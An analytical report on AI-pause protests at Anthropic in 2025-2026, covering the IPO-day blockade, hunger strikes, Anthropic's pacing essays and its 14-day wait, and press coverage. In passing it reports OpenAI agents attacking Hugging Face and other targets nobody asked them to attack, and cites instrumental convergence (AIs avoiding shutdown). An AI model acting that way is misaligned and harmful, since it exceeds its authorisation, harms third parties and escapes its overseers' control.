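The first arrests in November were in New York and involved activists from outside the pause movement. On Monday 9 November, members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit occupied the lobby of Anthropic's office there to protest against AI billionaires and the company's coming initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Their banner read "Block the IPO".

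Pak (2026) photographed the protest from start to finish in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC*. About a dozen people went into the lobby, one of them with a baby, and another dozen or two stayed on the street. After about fifteen minutes, perhaps two dozen police officers arrived and told everyone through a megaphone to leave or face arrest. Five protesters stayed. They sat on the floor after the police ushered the others out, and the police then arrested them.

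Some people, whom Pak took to be Anthropic employees, angrily pushed past the protesters. Others by the lifts smiled and took pictures, though they may have just enjoyed the unusual morning rather than wanted to stop the share sale.

### 19 November on Howard Street

The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of about 13%, in the largest public offering on record. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) gives these prices and the fullest account of the San Francisco protest. Much of it closely resembles KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026), so the two should probably count as one source where they agree. Pho's report for Mission Local is more useful as a check, because Mission Local had people at the scene.

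All three put the crowd at more than 100. It had rained heavily that week, and most of the protesters wore rain gear, though the sky cleared for a while. Focal News reported that dozens of them sat or stood in the doorway around noon. Private security guards asked them to leave, and when they didn't, the police came.

By 2:30 pm, Mission Local had seen at least four people in handcuffs for blocking the lobby's front doors. Most of the crowd had gone home by then, and those who remained chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one of the four away. The police then formed a wall in front of the doors, and Stop AI members kept walking around the building with their signs. Dozens of people had blocked the doorway but police arrested only four, so most of the others presumably moved when officers told them to or had already left.

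This was the first known blockade of Anthropic's headquarters. It was more disruptive than the one at OpenAI in February 2025, when the office was closed, because the protesters blocked the entrance for up to two and a half hours on a working day. None of the reports gives the number of employees kept out or mentions whether people could use another door. The blockade could not have affected the listing, because the protesters sat down at noon, or 3 pm in New York, an hour before the stock market closed, and the arrests came long after the close.

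Focal News reports that protesters had already been to the office at least once in the previous week, but gives no details. The earlier protest can't have been the 9 November occupation, which took place in New York ten days earlier.

### The speakers

David Krueger, the AI professor who had spoken at the march in March and before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, addressed the crowd again. KQED reported that Coxon was among the protesters, and Focal News lists him as one of the speakers.

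Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who had sat with Reichstadter during his fast, helped block the entrance. She told reporters that Anthropic was closer to recursive self-improvement than any other company and that it was "already out of control". She called the office a crime scene and said people had to take non-violent direct action there.

Her claim that Anthropic is the closest may be true, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how much of its own work Claude does, and a company that published less would look further behind even if it were not. Anthropic also had not said that anything was out of control. Thomas Sorgen had better evidence for saying that the chief executives admit their race threatens human extinction, since several of them have signed a statement to that effect.

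Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wanted governments to tell the companies that "you can't develop technology that you say will greatly endanger everyone's lives". The prospectus strengthened his argument. If a drug company told investors that its research might kill everyone, no regulator would accept the reply that its competitors were doing the same research. A defender of Anthropic could answer that regulators can stop a drug company without handing the drug to someone worse, but that is a reason to regulate every AI company, as Ladish wanted.

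### What a ban on self-improvement would cover

The protesters called for Anthropic and other AI companies to ban RSI, and some wanted lawmakers to impose rules on the whole industry. These demands were closer to Trazzi's coordinated pause than to Reichstadter's original demand that Anthropic stop regardless of what its rivals did.

It is less clear what they wanted to ban. KQED describes RSI as the idea that an AI could autonomously design and build its own successor. Anthropic had written in June that it had not reached that point, so a ban on this would have stopped little or nothing the company was known to be doing. Pho's wider definition includes AI systems that train or refine themselves. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, presumably including much of the code for training the next Claude. A ban covering this would change how almost every engineer at the company works.

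A workable rule would probably lie between these. A regulator might, for example, let models write code and run experiments but require a person to choose each experiment and approve the result. Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Inspectors can find a data centre and estimate how much computing a training run used, but they can't easily tell whether a person or a model had the idea for it. Tired or hurried researchers might also approve whatever the model suggested, and the records would look the same as if they had supervised it carefully.

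But a ban on RSI would also be much narrower than a general pause. Companies could keep improving their models in the slower, older way, with people doing the research. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could still want people to stay in charge of AI research, just as someone who liked Claude could support Trazzi's conditional pause.

### The arrests and the charges

Lieutenant Mark Moreno of the San Francisco police told Mission Local that the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released. The police department confirmed that officers had made arrests, but did not say how many or on what charges because the investigation was still going on. KQED reported "around four" arrests. Reporters have named only Reichstadter, and no charges are known.

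Any charges over the blockade at Anthropic may resemble those Kaufmyn faced in the OpenAI case, which were trespassing and interfering with a business. If so, prosecutors should find it easier this time to show that the protesters disrupted a business, because Anthropic's office was open.

Police treated Reichstadter much more mildly than in December 2025, when they jailed him for allegedly violating a judge's stay-away order. That order concerned OpenAI, which may be why he could expect to go home after blocking Anthropic's doors. A ticket gives the press a less dramatic story and makes it harder to carry out Stop AI's 2024 plan to keep blocking doors until a court held the protesters in custody.

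### The arrests at the Nasdaq

Earlier the same day, protesters in New York rushed to block the front door of the Nasdaq's building in Times Square. Police quickly arrested at least four of them, according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026). The group Stop Funding Billionaires organised the protest. One of its activists, Jose Gonzalez, also belonged to New York Communities for Change, which had helped occupy the lobby ten days earlier.

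Stop Funding Billionaires was mainly worried about pensions. Index funds hold much of ordinary people's retirement savings, and they buy the shares in a stock market index whatever the price. The group argued that early investors and insiders could sell their shares, while retirement savers would be left with the losses if the price collapsed. Gonzalez mentioned teachers, firefighters and civil servants. The fall on the first day is weak evidence either way, because the prices of new shares often swing and a saver's loss depends on what happens over years.

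The protesters also objected to the US military's use of Claude and to the water data centres consume. One of those arrested told Wilkins that their demand was to "freeze reckless AI development" and not to bail out technology companies when the bubble burst.

The New York protesters wanted a freeze because they thought AI was worth much less than investors believed, while the protesters in San Francisco wanted a pause because they thought it might soon become powerful enough to kill everyone. A company can be both overpriced and dangerous, and KQED found people on Howard Street who were worried about a bubble too. But if the bubble had burst the next day, many of the New York protesters would have felt vindicated, while Coxon and Krueger would still have wanted to know what the remaining companies were building.

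### Elliot Callender's fast

Callender had protested at both Anthropic and OpenAI in the previous few months. On 23 November he started posting daily updates about his hunger strike at Anthropic, telling the company to "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The next day a second person joined the fast, apparently Sky Parker, who planned to go without food for four days. On Thanksgiving, 26 November, several other people sat with them around a table laid with empty plates.

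Callender published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them came true. TechSpot described all eight.

| What would end the fast | Who could bring it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic alone |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral treaty | Anthropic alone |
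| Governments ratify a treaty halting further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI in the United States | Governments |
| Someone offers a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers anywhere |
| Callender finds a better use for his time, such as work on improving human cognition | Callender |
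| His health gets worse than limits he has set | Callender |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody, on purpose |

Anthropic could grant two of these demands by itself, and only the warning is at all likely. The warning would have to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid being shut down. It would also have to say how long researchers have been discussing extinction, and refer users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic might be glad to publicise that incident because it involved a competitor.

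The best argument for the warning is that Anthropic had just told investors much the same thing. It is odd for a company to warn investors, who might lose money, but not its users, who have as much to lose from an existential risk. But the law requires companies to warn investors, and "AI might kill everyone" is much blunter than what Anthropic told them. Many users would also think the warning meant that the chatbot they were using was about to do something terrible, whereas Callender, as far as is known, fears what such systems could become.

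Anthropic could also halt its research, but the terms would probably put it out of business. It would have to spend four fifths of its revenue on lobbying and pay for its staff and computers with the rest, while its models fell further behind. The treaty is presumably one between the United States and China, which Samuel Shadrach wanted when he fasted in 2025.

Callender also asked Californians to phone Governor Gavin Newsom's office and request a special session of the legislature on RSI. This request is more realistic than most of his conditions. A law passed in that session would not meet any of them as written, because he said the state should use executive powers, but he would surely accept the law.

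The remaining conditions are mostly about when it would make sense for him to give up. He seems to be interested in a new theory of agents because it might help researchers predict or control what an AI will do, and in human cognition because cleverer people might have a better chance of solving the problem. It is hard to see how either could happen in the few weeks a person can survive without food.

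### How his terms compare with Reichstadter's

Reichstadter had also given Anthropic a choice between a large demand, that it halt its work and try to stop the race, and a small one, a meeting with Dario Amodei. Callender's demand for a halt and a lobbying budget is nearly the same as Reichstadter's large demand, with a percentage added.

The small demands are quite different. A meeting would have taken an hour of Amodei's time and perhaps encouraged other people to fast, but hardly anyone except Reichstadter would have learned anything from it. Callender's warning would go to about 250 million people, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). It would be a much bigger concession for Anthropic, because no company wants to say this to its customers when its competitors do not. Callender's partial answer was that if Anthropic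 agreed, he would go to OpenAI and demand the same thing.

Callender also made it easier for himself to stop. He could end his fast on health grounds, or because he had thought of something more useful to do, and still keep to what he had written. Reichstadter had said he would stay until Amodei answered him, and had to break his word when his body began to shut down. Being able to stop safely makes Callender less likely to be hurt and does not make the fast any worse at getting attention, though critics could object, as they did in 2025, that Anthropic can ignore a man who does not intend to die.

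The hunger strike may not be very safe, though. Callender said he could go 40 days or more, and *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quoted him as saying that it "would be bad press for Anthropic" if he had to. The Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 died after 46 to 73 days. Forty days would bring him close to that range, so his safety depends heavily on where he set his limits and whether he will still be thinking clearly enough to respect them.

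InternetUA reports that Callender spoke to several Anthropic employees, and to people he believed had links to the investment firm a16z, and that he found them sympathetic. That is his own impression, and they may just have been polite to someone who hadn't eaten for days. The report may also be inaccurate, because InternetUA got the story through another outlet, and the same article says he wanted to avoid a longer fast to spare Anthropic bad publicity, which is nearly the opposite of how his remark reads in English. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment.

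### How long the fast has lasted

On 27 November, Davis reported that Callender was on the fifth day of his fast, while TechSpot and Ferreira reported that he was on the third. Davis's count is correct. It matches Callender's own Thanksgiving post, which he labelled day 4, and a photograph from 30 November in which the sign beside him reads "Hunger strike day 8". The other two seem to have relied on an update he gave on 25 November, his third day, without adjusting the number.

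On 2 December, Callender was on his tenth day and still outside Anthropic, according to the latest report, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). There has been no report since then that he has stopped or that Anthropic has agreed to the warning. If he has continued, Saturday 5 December is day 13.

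## What Anthropic has said and done in reply

Anthropic is not known to have publicly answered any of the people who fasted, marched or blocked doors at its offices. But during 2026 the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a lot about slowing AI down. They came close to accepting a conditional pause but refused to stop alone, and they set a limit on self-improving AI that was much weaker than the ban the protesters wanted.

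### Replies to the protesters

| Protest | Comment from Anthropic | Contact with protesters | Guards and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichstadter's fast, September 2025 | None by mid-September, none known later | A lobby guard took his letter, but Amodei did not meet him | No known attempt to remove him |
| March, 21 March 2026 | None known | None known | None known |
| March, 11 July 2026 | Declined to comment | None known | None known |
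| New York lobby, 9 November 2026 | None known | None known | Police arrested five |
| Blockade, 19 November 2026 | None known | None known | Guards asked people to leave, then police arrested four |
| Callender's fast, from 23 November 2026 | No immediate reply to a reporter | Callender says he talked to several employees | No known attempt to remove him |

The entry for mid-September 2025 comes from The San Francisco Standard, and Davis was the reporter who asked about Callender. It is unclear who called the police in November, or whether the guards on Howard Street worked for Anthropic or for the building's owner. OpenAI called 911 when Stop AI chained its doors in 2025, and a judge later ordered Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI. No such order is known to protect Anthropic. But most of the protesters at Anthropic were on a public pavement and blocked no one, so leaving them alone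 caused the company little trouble.

Anthropic has not explained its silence. It may have feared that answering one hunger striker would encourage others. Legal caution before the share sale is a less likely reason, because Anthropic was just as quiet in 2025 and Amodei published a long essay about AI risk while the company was preparing the sale.

In its June 2026 essay on self-improving AI, Anthropic promised to organise conversations about slowing down AI development and to include civil society in them. It also wrote that people outside AI companies should take part. Inviting Michaël Trazzi or David Krueger would have been an easy way to begin, but neither is known to have been invited.

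In September, Evan Hubinger, who ran Anthropic's alignment science, agreed with his former colleague Jacob Coxon that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. This is one of the protesters' main claims. Hubinger was not answering them, but his statement is the closest thing to a reply from a named employee. InternetUA does not name any of the employees Callender says he talked to.

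### How close Anthropic came to a conditional pause

The marchers in March had asked each company to promise that it would pause if every other major developer did. On 4 June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its leading rivals could be seen to do the same. This fell short of a promise, and it left room to slow down instead of stopping. It also applied only once someone had built a way to check that everyone was complying. That condition is reasonable, and Trazzi's group had itself asked for independent auditors. By the July march, the activists mostly needed Anthropic to turn its expectation into a commitment.

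In their essay, Favaro and Clark explained why checking compliance with a pause would be hard. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and its chips and electricity have many ordinary uses. An agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Favaro and Clark pointed to the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that countries can set up such inspections. The treaty got nearly 2,700 missiles destroyed, but the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

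*Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not think Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares a few days earlier, and it did not answer the magazine's questions about how a slowdown would work. Giansiracusa also thought there was no chance of one because Elon Musk would never agree to it. Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay in September, though that response did not commit him to anything.

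By early December, Amodei was discussing a conditional pause himself. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that he would support one only as a verifiable global freeze that included China. *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026) presents him as less supportive. In that account, he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but he doubted it would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and chip export controls. This position is more consistent with what he had written a week earlier, and it falls short of the public promise Trazzi wanted.

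The response from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was similar. He did not respond publicly to Trazzi and Denys Sheremet while they were fasting outside his office. In January 2026, an interviewer in Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought he would. That was most of what the two men had asked for, but the question was hypothetical and his answer did not commit DeepMind to anything. Anthropic's statement in June was more considered, because it was written and set out what a credible pause would need, but neither company has committed to pausing.

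### Why Amodei refuses a general pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said companies should take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had.

His plan began with evaluators who would work inside each frontier company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and its evaluators had started work by the end of November. It left the steps that would slow AI development to agreement among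 companies and governments.

Amodei conceded more to the activists than he had before. He thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But he also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compared studying those problems in such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

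This is a good point about research, but the activists also wanted a treaty, and treaties take a long time. Favaro and Clark had written in June that arms-control inspections took decades to build and that "We don't have that long." If they are right, there was good reason to start work on a treaty in 2023.

Amodei was blunter on 30 November, a week into Callender's fast, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI's benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely.

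Amodei argues that developers can change the chance that building AI ends in disaster. He thinks it depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If that is right, it matters who the developers are, which is Anthropic's usual case for continuing to compete in AI development. This argument is better than the common one that someone else would build AI anyway.

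He also thinks Anthropic can make its rivals more careful by staying. When recruits accept a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top", and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

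He also thinks delay would do harm. In the September essay he wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people whom AI could have saved would die because of a long pause.

Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore running, and drawing its rivals into, both a race towards superintelligence and a race towards better safety practices. He thinks the second doesn't justify the first because even the best practices are, in his view, woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still get others to improve their practices. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all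 its influence.

Amodei's position depends on the belief that AI can be built safely. "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop," he writes in brackets. Taken literally, this is a promise to stop alone, whatever rivals do, which is what Reichstadter had wanted. But Amodei gives no test for when Anthropic would have to change its mind, and the company had dropped its formal promise to pause in February. PauseAI wants developers to stop until they can show that their systems are safe, whereas Amodei would continue until he became convinced that they could not be made safe. If Hubinger is right that there is no plan yet, nobody can currently show that AI can or cannot be built safely, and under Amodei's rule the work would continue in the meantime.

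Reichstadter had also asked Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. The two essays address a slightly different question, which is why Amodei thinks Anthropic reduces the danger. Someone could accept his whole argument and still think he should have asked the people exposed to that danger. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how AI is used, but the people outside his office wanted a say in whether he should build it.

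### The 14-day wait

The November protesters mainly wanted Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's second essay limited this work. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Anthropic also postponed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026).

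Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. He chose 14 days for Anthropic as an experiment. He argued that even a short delay prevents the tightest loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next one, and gives people time to study the new model first. The software developer Manton Reece agreed, writing in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) that two weeks was not long but would be effective at limiting the "recursive" part.

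The new essay appalled the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe choice was to stop. After reading the new essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have described the car as slowing only to 85 km/h.

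Häggström supposed, optimistically, that dangerous self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude. Under the law Amodei proposes, six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which might give researchers roughly the extra year or two he wanted for them in September. Anthropic's own rule sets a wait of 14 days, so six waits would total only 12 weeks. Both totals overstate the time gained, because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait.

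The 14-day rule met none of Callender's conditions, and Pho found him still fasting two days later. Amodei also wants the US government to have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. This proposal would matter more to the activists if it became law, because the decision to stop would no longer belong only to a company that loses money by stopping. In June he had already wanted mandatory testing for dangers that included loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

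Critics had a reason to doubt the two essays because of what Anthropic did between them. On 5 November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. Less than eight weeks had passed since Amodei's call, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether he acted on it. The postponed training run is better evidence that he did, if it doesn't start before January.

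### Whether protest moved Anthropic

Amodei gave two reasons for calling for a slowdown, neither of them the protests. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He also told CBS News that the "exponential" pace was a warning sign (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026).

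These reasons are believable, though people don't always give their real ones. Earlier in the year, Amodei had written that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of concrete danger, and some emerged over the summer.

Pressure from employees probably mattered too. On 28 July, staff at several leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A GitHub user's copy of the list from that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They urged governments to help develop the technical and institutional means of keeping AI under human oversight (Criminal Law Library Blog), but did not ask for a halt.

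Amodei gave his essay the letter's name and linked to its website, which is unusually direct evidence that the letter influenced him. But it may have influenced his wording more than his views, because the employees' letter asked governments for ways to verify a slowdown, and Anthropic had called for the same thing nearly eight weeks earlier.

Coxon resigned four days before the essay was published, and a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) connected the two. By Amodei's own theory, a resignation like this should worry a company that recruits people on its reputation for caution. But the essay was 3,800 words long and committed Anthropic to letting outsiders into its offices. The company is unlikely to have prepared all of that in four days, so the resignation may have affected the essay's timing more than its content.

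Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favor a slowdown. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If everyone slows down together, the leader keeps its lead, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This supports Karpf's view that someone other than Amodei should set the pace, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

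The evidence that the protesters influenced Anthropic is mostly timing. Amodei announced the 14-day wait 11 days after the blockade and a week after Callender stopped eating, and the wait addressed what they were protesting. But he had already named self-improvement as his first concern in September, and a company planning to start a large training run in November would probably have decided on a delay before the protesters sat down on the 19th. The earlier protests are worse evidence of influence, because Anthropic weakened its promise to pause five months after Reichstadter began his fast.

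Nobody inside Anthropic is known to have joined the protesters in pressing for a meeting with Reichstadter or a label reading "AI might kill everyone", and the company has granted neither. It has moved closer to the protesters' position on verification and the pace of development, where its own staff and other researchers wanted much the same thing. This suggests that the protests had little direct effect.

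The protests may have had some effect through employees. Ronak Mehta was urging AI company staff to join the July march less than three weeks before the open letter came out, and some people may have both marched and signed the letter. Coxon is the only former Anthropic employee known to have stood with the protesters, and he did so after resigning.

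## How the press reported the protests

Most reporters told their readers that the protesters feared AI would kill everyone. Fewer explained why anyone would think so, and hardly any asked an independent expert whether it was true. The protests got more coverage in November 2026 than in September 2025, apparently mainly because Anthropic was holding the largest share sale on record.

### Ten reports compared

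The table compares a convenience sample of ten reports from eight outlets. Three are from Futurism, whose writers rarely praise AI companies. The sample leaves out The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, which covered the 2025 fasts. La Vie Zine's *Anthropic’s IPO day marked by celebration, caution, and protests* (2026) appears to be a reprint from The San Francisco Standard, judging by the photo credits. "Yes" in the third column means the reporter gave some reason why people might lose control of AI, and "in part" means the reasoning was thin or incomplete.

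| Report | Name for the protesters | Explains their argument | Outside expert | Anthropic's reply | Says why Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins, September 2025, day 3 | "Anti-AI activist" | In part | None, but quotes another campaigner | Not mentioned | No |
| Business Insider, September 2025 | "Activist" | In part | Geoffrey Hinton, from a podcast | Asked, no immediate reply | No |
| Wilkins, September 2025, day 9 | "Anti-AGI protester" | Yes | None | Not mentioned | Yes |
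| The San Francisco Standard, September 2025 | "Activist" | In part | Hinton, as cited by protesters | No public response | In part |
| Zhou, September 2025 | "Resident" | Yes | Gary Marcus, from another interview | Not mentioned | No |
| Campbell, March 2026 | "Protesters" | In part | One, on federal policy | Not mentioned | No |
| Futurism, March 2026 | "Protestors" | In part | None | Not mentioned | No |
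| Goldman, April 2026 | "Anti-AI groups" | No | Two, on radicalisation | Not relevant | No |
| La Vie Zine, November 2026 | "Protestors" | In part | None | Not mentioned | No |
| Davis, November 2026 | "Someone going by the name Elliot Callender" | In part | None | Asked, no immediate reply | In part |

Only Business Insider and Davis mention asking Anthropic for comment. Some of the others may have asked without saying so.

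None of the ten interviewed an independent expert about whether AI might kill everyone. Campbell talked to Ahmed Banafa of San Jose State University, but about the White House's plans for AI law, which Banafa compared to the rule that shields social media companies from lawsuits. The two researchers Goldman quoted disagreed about whether frightening predictions radicalise people. Business Insider and Zhou reused quotations that others had obtained from Hinton and Marcus. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about extinction, had said that many people in big companies were playing down the risk. Marcus, a New York University scientist, had said that AI didn't work very well yet, though a future system might be clever enough to outwit people.

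The lack of an expert is a serious omission, and reporters could easily have found one, because plenty of AI researchers on both sides talk to the press. Readers had to judge the claim mostly by the person making it, and a man who goes without food for weeks shows that he believes what he says but could still be wrong.

### What reporters called them

The press often called the protests "anti-AI". KQED used the label for those of November 2026, as Wilkins and Goldman had for earlier ones. It was too broad for some protesters. Reichstadter told Business Insider that limited systems could do great things, and some who protested at OpenAI in March were loyal Claude users. "Anti-AGI", which Wilkins used six days after "anti-AI", is more accurate.

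On the day of the share sale, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) described the crowd as "AI researchers and community members". This sounds much more respectable than "anti-AI", and it was accurate, though no short label would fit all the protesters. A charter bus had brought some of them from Berkeley, including Sam Watts, a visitor from London who works in AI cybersecurity. Cynthia Papermaster, one of the people who started the sit-in, was a local organiser for the peace group Code Pink.

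Fortune used the word "doomer" in a headline about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, not about the hunger strikers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

### From marketing hype to profitable warnings

Some reports treated the fasts mainly as a curiosity. Business Insider wrote that as AI advances, "so too does the desperation of those trying to stop it". The headline of Ferreira's story presented Callender's fast as a threat, with the words "threatens to go 40+ days".

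Other reporters were more sympathetic. The San Francisco Standard described Reichstadter coaching Denys Sheremet on vitamins and electrolytes over a video call. Zhou introduced Reichstadter as a former business owner who had put a 20-year career on hold. SFGATE's headline contrasted one man's hunger strike with a company worth $183 billion. These details probably made readers more willing to listen to him, though they are not evidence about AI.

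Wilkins was sympathetic to Reichstadter but sceptical of the danger he was protesting about. In his day 3 report, he wrote that scholars thought AGI was probably decades away, if it ever came. They saw talk of a race to build it as "a calculated campaign" by technology companies to hold on to investors, frighten regulators and win defence contracts. If they were right, Reichstadter's hunger strike was a response to the companies' own marketing. Wilkins did not point this out, and presented him as someone the industry could not win over.

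In March 2026, Futurism quoted Michaël Trazzi on extinction in its report on the march, then suggested that whether Claude would start killing everyone "may be beside the point", because the US military was already using it to pick targets. Military use is a reasonable worry, but it was not why Trazzi had organised the march.

The claim that AGI was decades away now looks wrong. A determined sceptic could also dismiss Anthropic's disclosure to investors about self-improving AI as marketing, but it was in a legal filing, and Coxon had already said, as an insider, that the fear was sincere.

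In November 2026, Pho wrote in Mission Local that the protesters had come to remind people that Anthropic had "invoked the end of the world to get to this lucrative moment". A week later, TechSpot made the same point more lightly, writing that Callender wanted a warning that AI might kill everyone, "which, in fairness, it [Anthropic] warned could happen" in its prospectus.

This framing gives readers a reason to be angry at Anthropic whether or not the danger is real, because the company is getting rich either from a false alarm or by putting everyone in danger. That probably helped the story appeal to people who disagree about AI. But the framing also lets reporters avoid asking whether the warning is true, which is the question that matters most to the protesters.

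*No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) covered the New York protest differently. It listed nine groups outside the Nasdaq, including Climate Defiance, the city's Democratic Socialists and Act Up NYC. None of the nine was a pause group. Their signs read "Stop Tech Oligarchs" and "Freeze AI". KQED's summary said the protests in both cities were "over AI risk", which is misleading unless that includes the risk of a stock market crash.

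### From the first fast to the share sale

Futurism and Business Insider were among the first to report on Reichstadter, and San Francisco outlets followed in the second week. National media also covered the London fasts. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post announcing a 22-minute documentary, Trazzi listed The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News among the outlets that had featured the protest. He presented the film as his answer to Mikhail Samin, who had doubted that the strikes would do any good. The list shows that Trazzi got attention, which was one of his aims, but not how readers responded.

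In November 2026 at least eight outlets covered the protests on the day of the share sale, including two local broadcasters and the international news agency AFP. Any publication that subscribes to AFP could run its report, *'We don't want to die'* (2026). Coverage abroad had started a day earlier with the MisAnthropic Statement. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported on the statement in The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, with a Reuters photograph of protest messages outside Anthropic's headquarters.

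The protesters can't be credited with most of this increase, because reporters were already writing about Anthropic that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026) gives about as much space to the money raised as to the protest. Callender's fast is a useful comparison because it began four days later and didn't coincide with a share sale. The outlets known to have covered it in its first ten days are three technology sites, Mission Local and a Ukrainian news site. Reichstadter got roughly the same coverage in his first two weeks, so a hunger strike at Anthropic doesn't seem to have become much bigger news in a year. However, Thanksgiving fell in the first week of Callender's fast, which may have reduced the coverage.

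The people reporters quoted changed more. In 2025 they were mostly the strikers. By November 2026 reporters could also quote or name Coxon, David Krueger, Jeffrey Ladish and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could harm humanity. Kokotajlo told the crowd that he thought there was "a vibe shift happening", with the public becoming more aware of the danger. These four know far more about AI than most protesters, but they had come to support the protest, so they were not independent experts.

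Rob Thubron covered both fasts for TechSpot. His 2025 story, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, which he posted as midian182, began with the tag "WTF?!" In 2026 he wrote that many people were worried about self-improving AI and that "their concerns are understandable". He is only one writer, but his change of tone matches the shift that Kokotajlo described.

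### Errors and how they spread

Reporters agreed that Reichstadter was 45 in September 2025. Goldman also gave his age as 45 in April 2026, which could be right if Reichstadter had not had a birthday in between.

Press reports appear to differ on how long the fast lasted. According to a summary of Field's *Protester's Hunger Strike Against AGI Development at Anthropic Headquarters*, a report for The Verge, the protester had been fasting since 31 August, the day he ate his last dinner. Counting from that day through 30 September gives 31 days. Davis wrote that the fast lasted 30 days but linked to a story that apparently counted 31.

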